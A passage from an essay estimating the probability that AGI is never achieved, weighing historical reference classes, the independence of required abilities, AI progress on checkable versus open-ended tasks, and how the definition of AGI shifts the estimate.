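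Another reference class is much more favourable. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. The paper doesn't propose a base rate, but using such general-purpose technologies as the reference class would give a failure rate of zero. Both classes suffer from selection effects, because people remember ancient ambitions partly for how difficult they proved, and call a technology general-purpose only after it has found many uses.

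No reference class fits AGI closely, so forecasters have good reason to report a wide range. The historical record is still worth using, because without it they would have to rely on intuition to set the probability that AGI never arrives.

Many of the surveyed technologies were also narrow products. A narrow product can fail even when people achieve its purpose another way, as happened with amorphous silicon solar cells. AGI is a broader goal, so engineers can reach it by more routes. But AGI needs many abilities, and one permanent gap could be enough to prevent it. If it needs ten abilities and each has an independent 2% chance of staying out of reach, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the same obstacle would block all ten, the chance is 2%. Language models learned to translate, write programs and prove theorems by broadly similar methods, which suggests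 that the abilities are far from independent.

AI has attracted much more money than most of the surveyed technologies, and it already does part of what AGI would do. The calculation already includes this partial success, so lowering π because of it would count the same evidence twice. The money is a better reason to lower π. Yokoo's list suggests how much priority might matter. If its 13 topics are the only ones missing among the 100 most important, the missing share is 13% instead of 30%, and the final estimate falls to 2%. But fusion power has also attracted billions, and in Benkert and Letina's model, continued investment doesn't guarantee success.

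### Checkable and open-ended work

A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but it is much harder to check whether a research question is worthwhile. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

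The most serious objection to the factor of five is that machines might have made the same progress on checkable tasks even if open-ended work were permanently beyond them. If that progress was equally likely either way, it is no evidence that AGI is achievable, and the probability that AGI never arrives stays at 18%. If the progress was only twice as likely when AGI is achievable, that probability falls to 10%.

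However, the gap can grow while AI improves at both kinds of task. For example, AI has improved rapidly at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Many of those projects have no single correct answer, though a client's brief is more definite than a research problem. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat their research tests with better models. Their results are a reason to reduce the factor from five to perhaps three, which would raise the probability that AGI never arrives from 4% to 7%.

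### The effect of the definition

*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute the concepts of intelligence and generality themselves. We can still calculate a probability that AGI never arrives, because the calculation needs only a stated test, and people can agree on a test without agreeing on what intelligence is.

The probability that AGI never arrives depends on the test used to define it. The central estimate of 4% is for a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Davidson's test is stricter, because the system must match any human and cost no more than a human does, so the probability that no system ever passes it must be at least 4%.

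Davidson concedes that his method may not reflect small changes in the definition of AGI. The calculation from the Japanese surveys has the same weakness, since it uses the same technologies whichever test of AGI the forecaster chooses. A harder test mainly changes how much weight today's progress deserves. For example, success at freelance projects is better evidence that a machine will do ordinary office work than that one will ever make discoveries like Einstein's. A forecaster who reduced the progress factor from five to two for that reason would put the chance of machines never passing the harder test at 10%.
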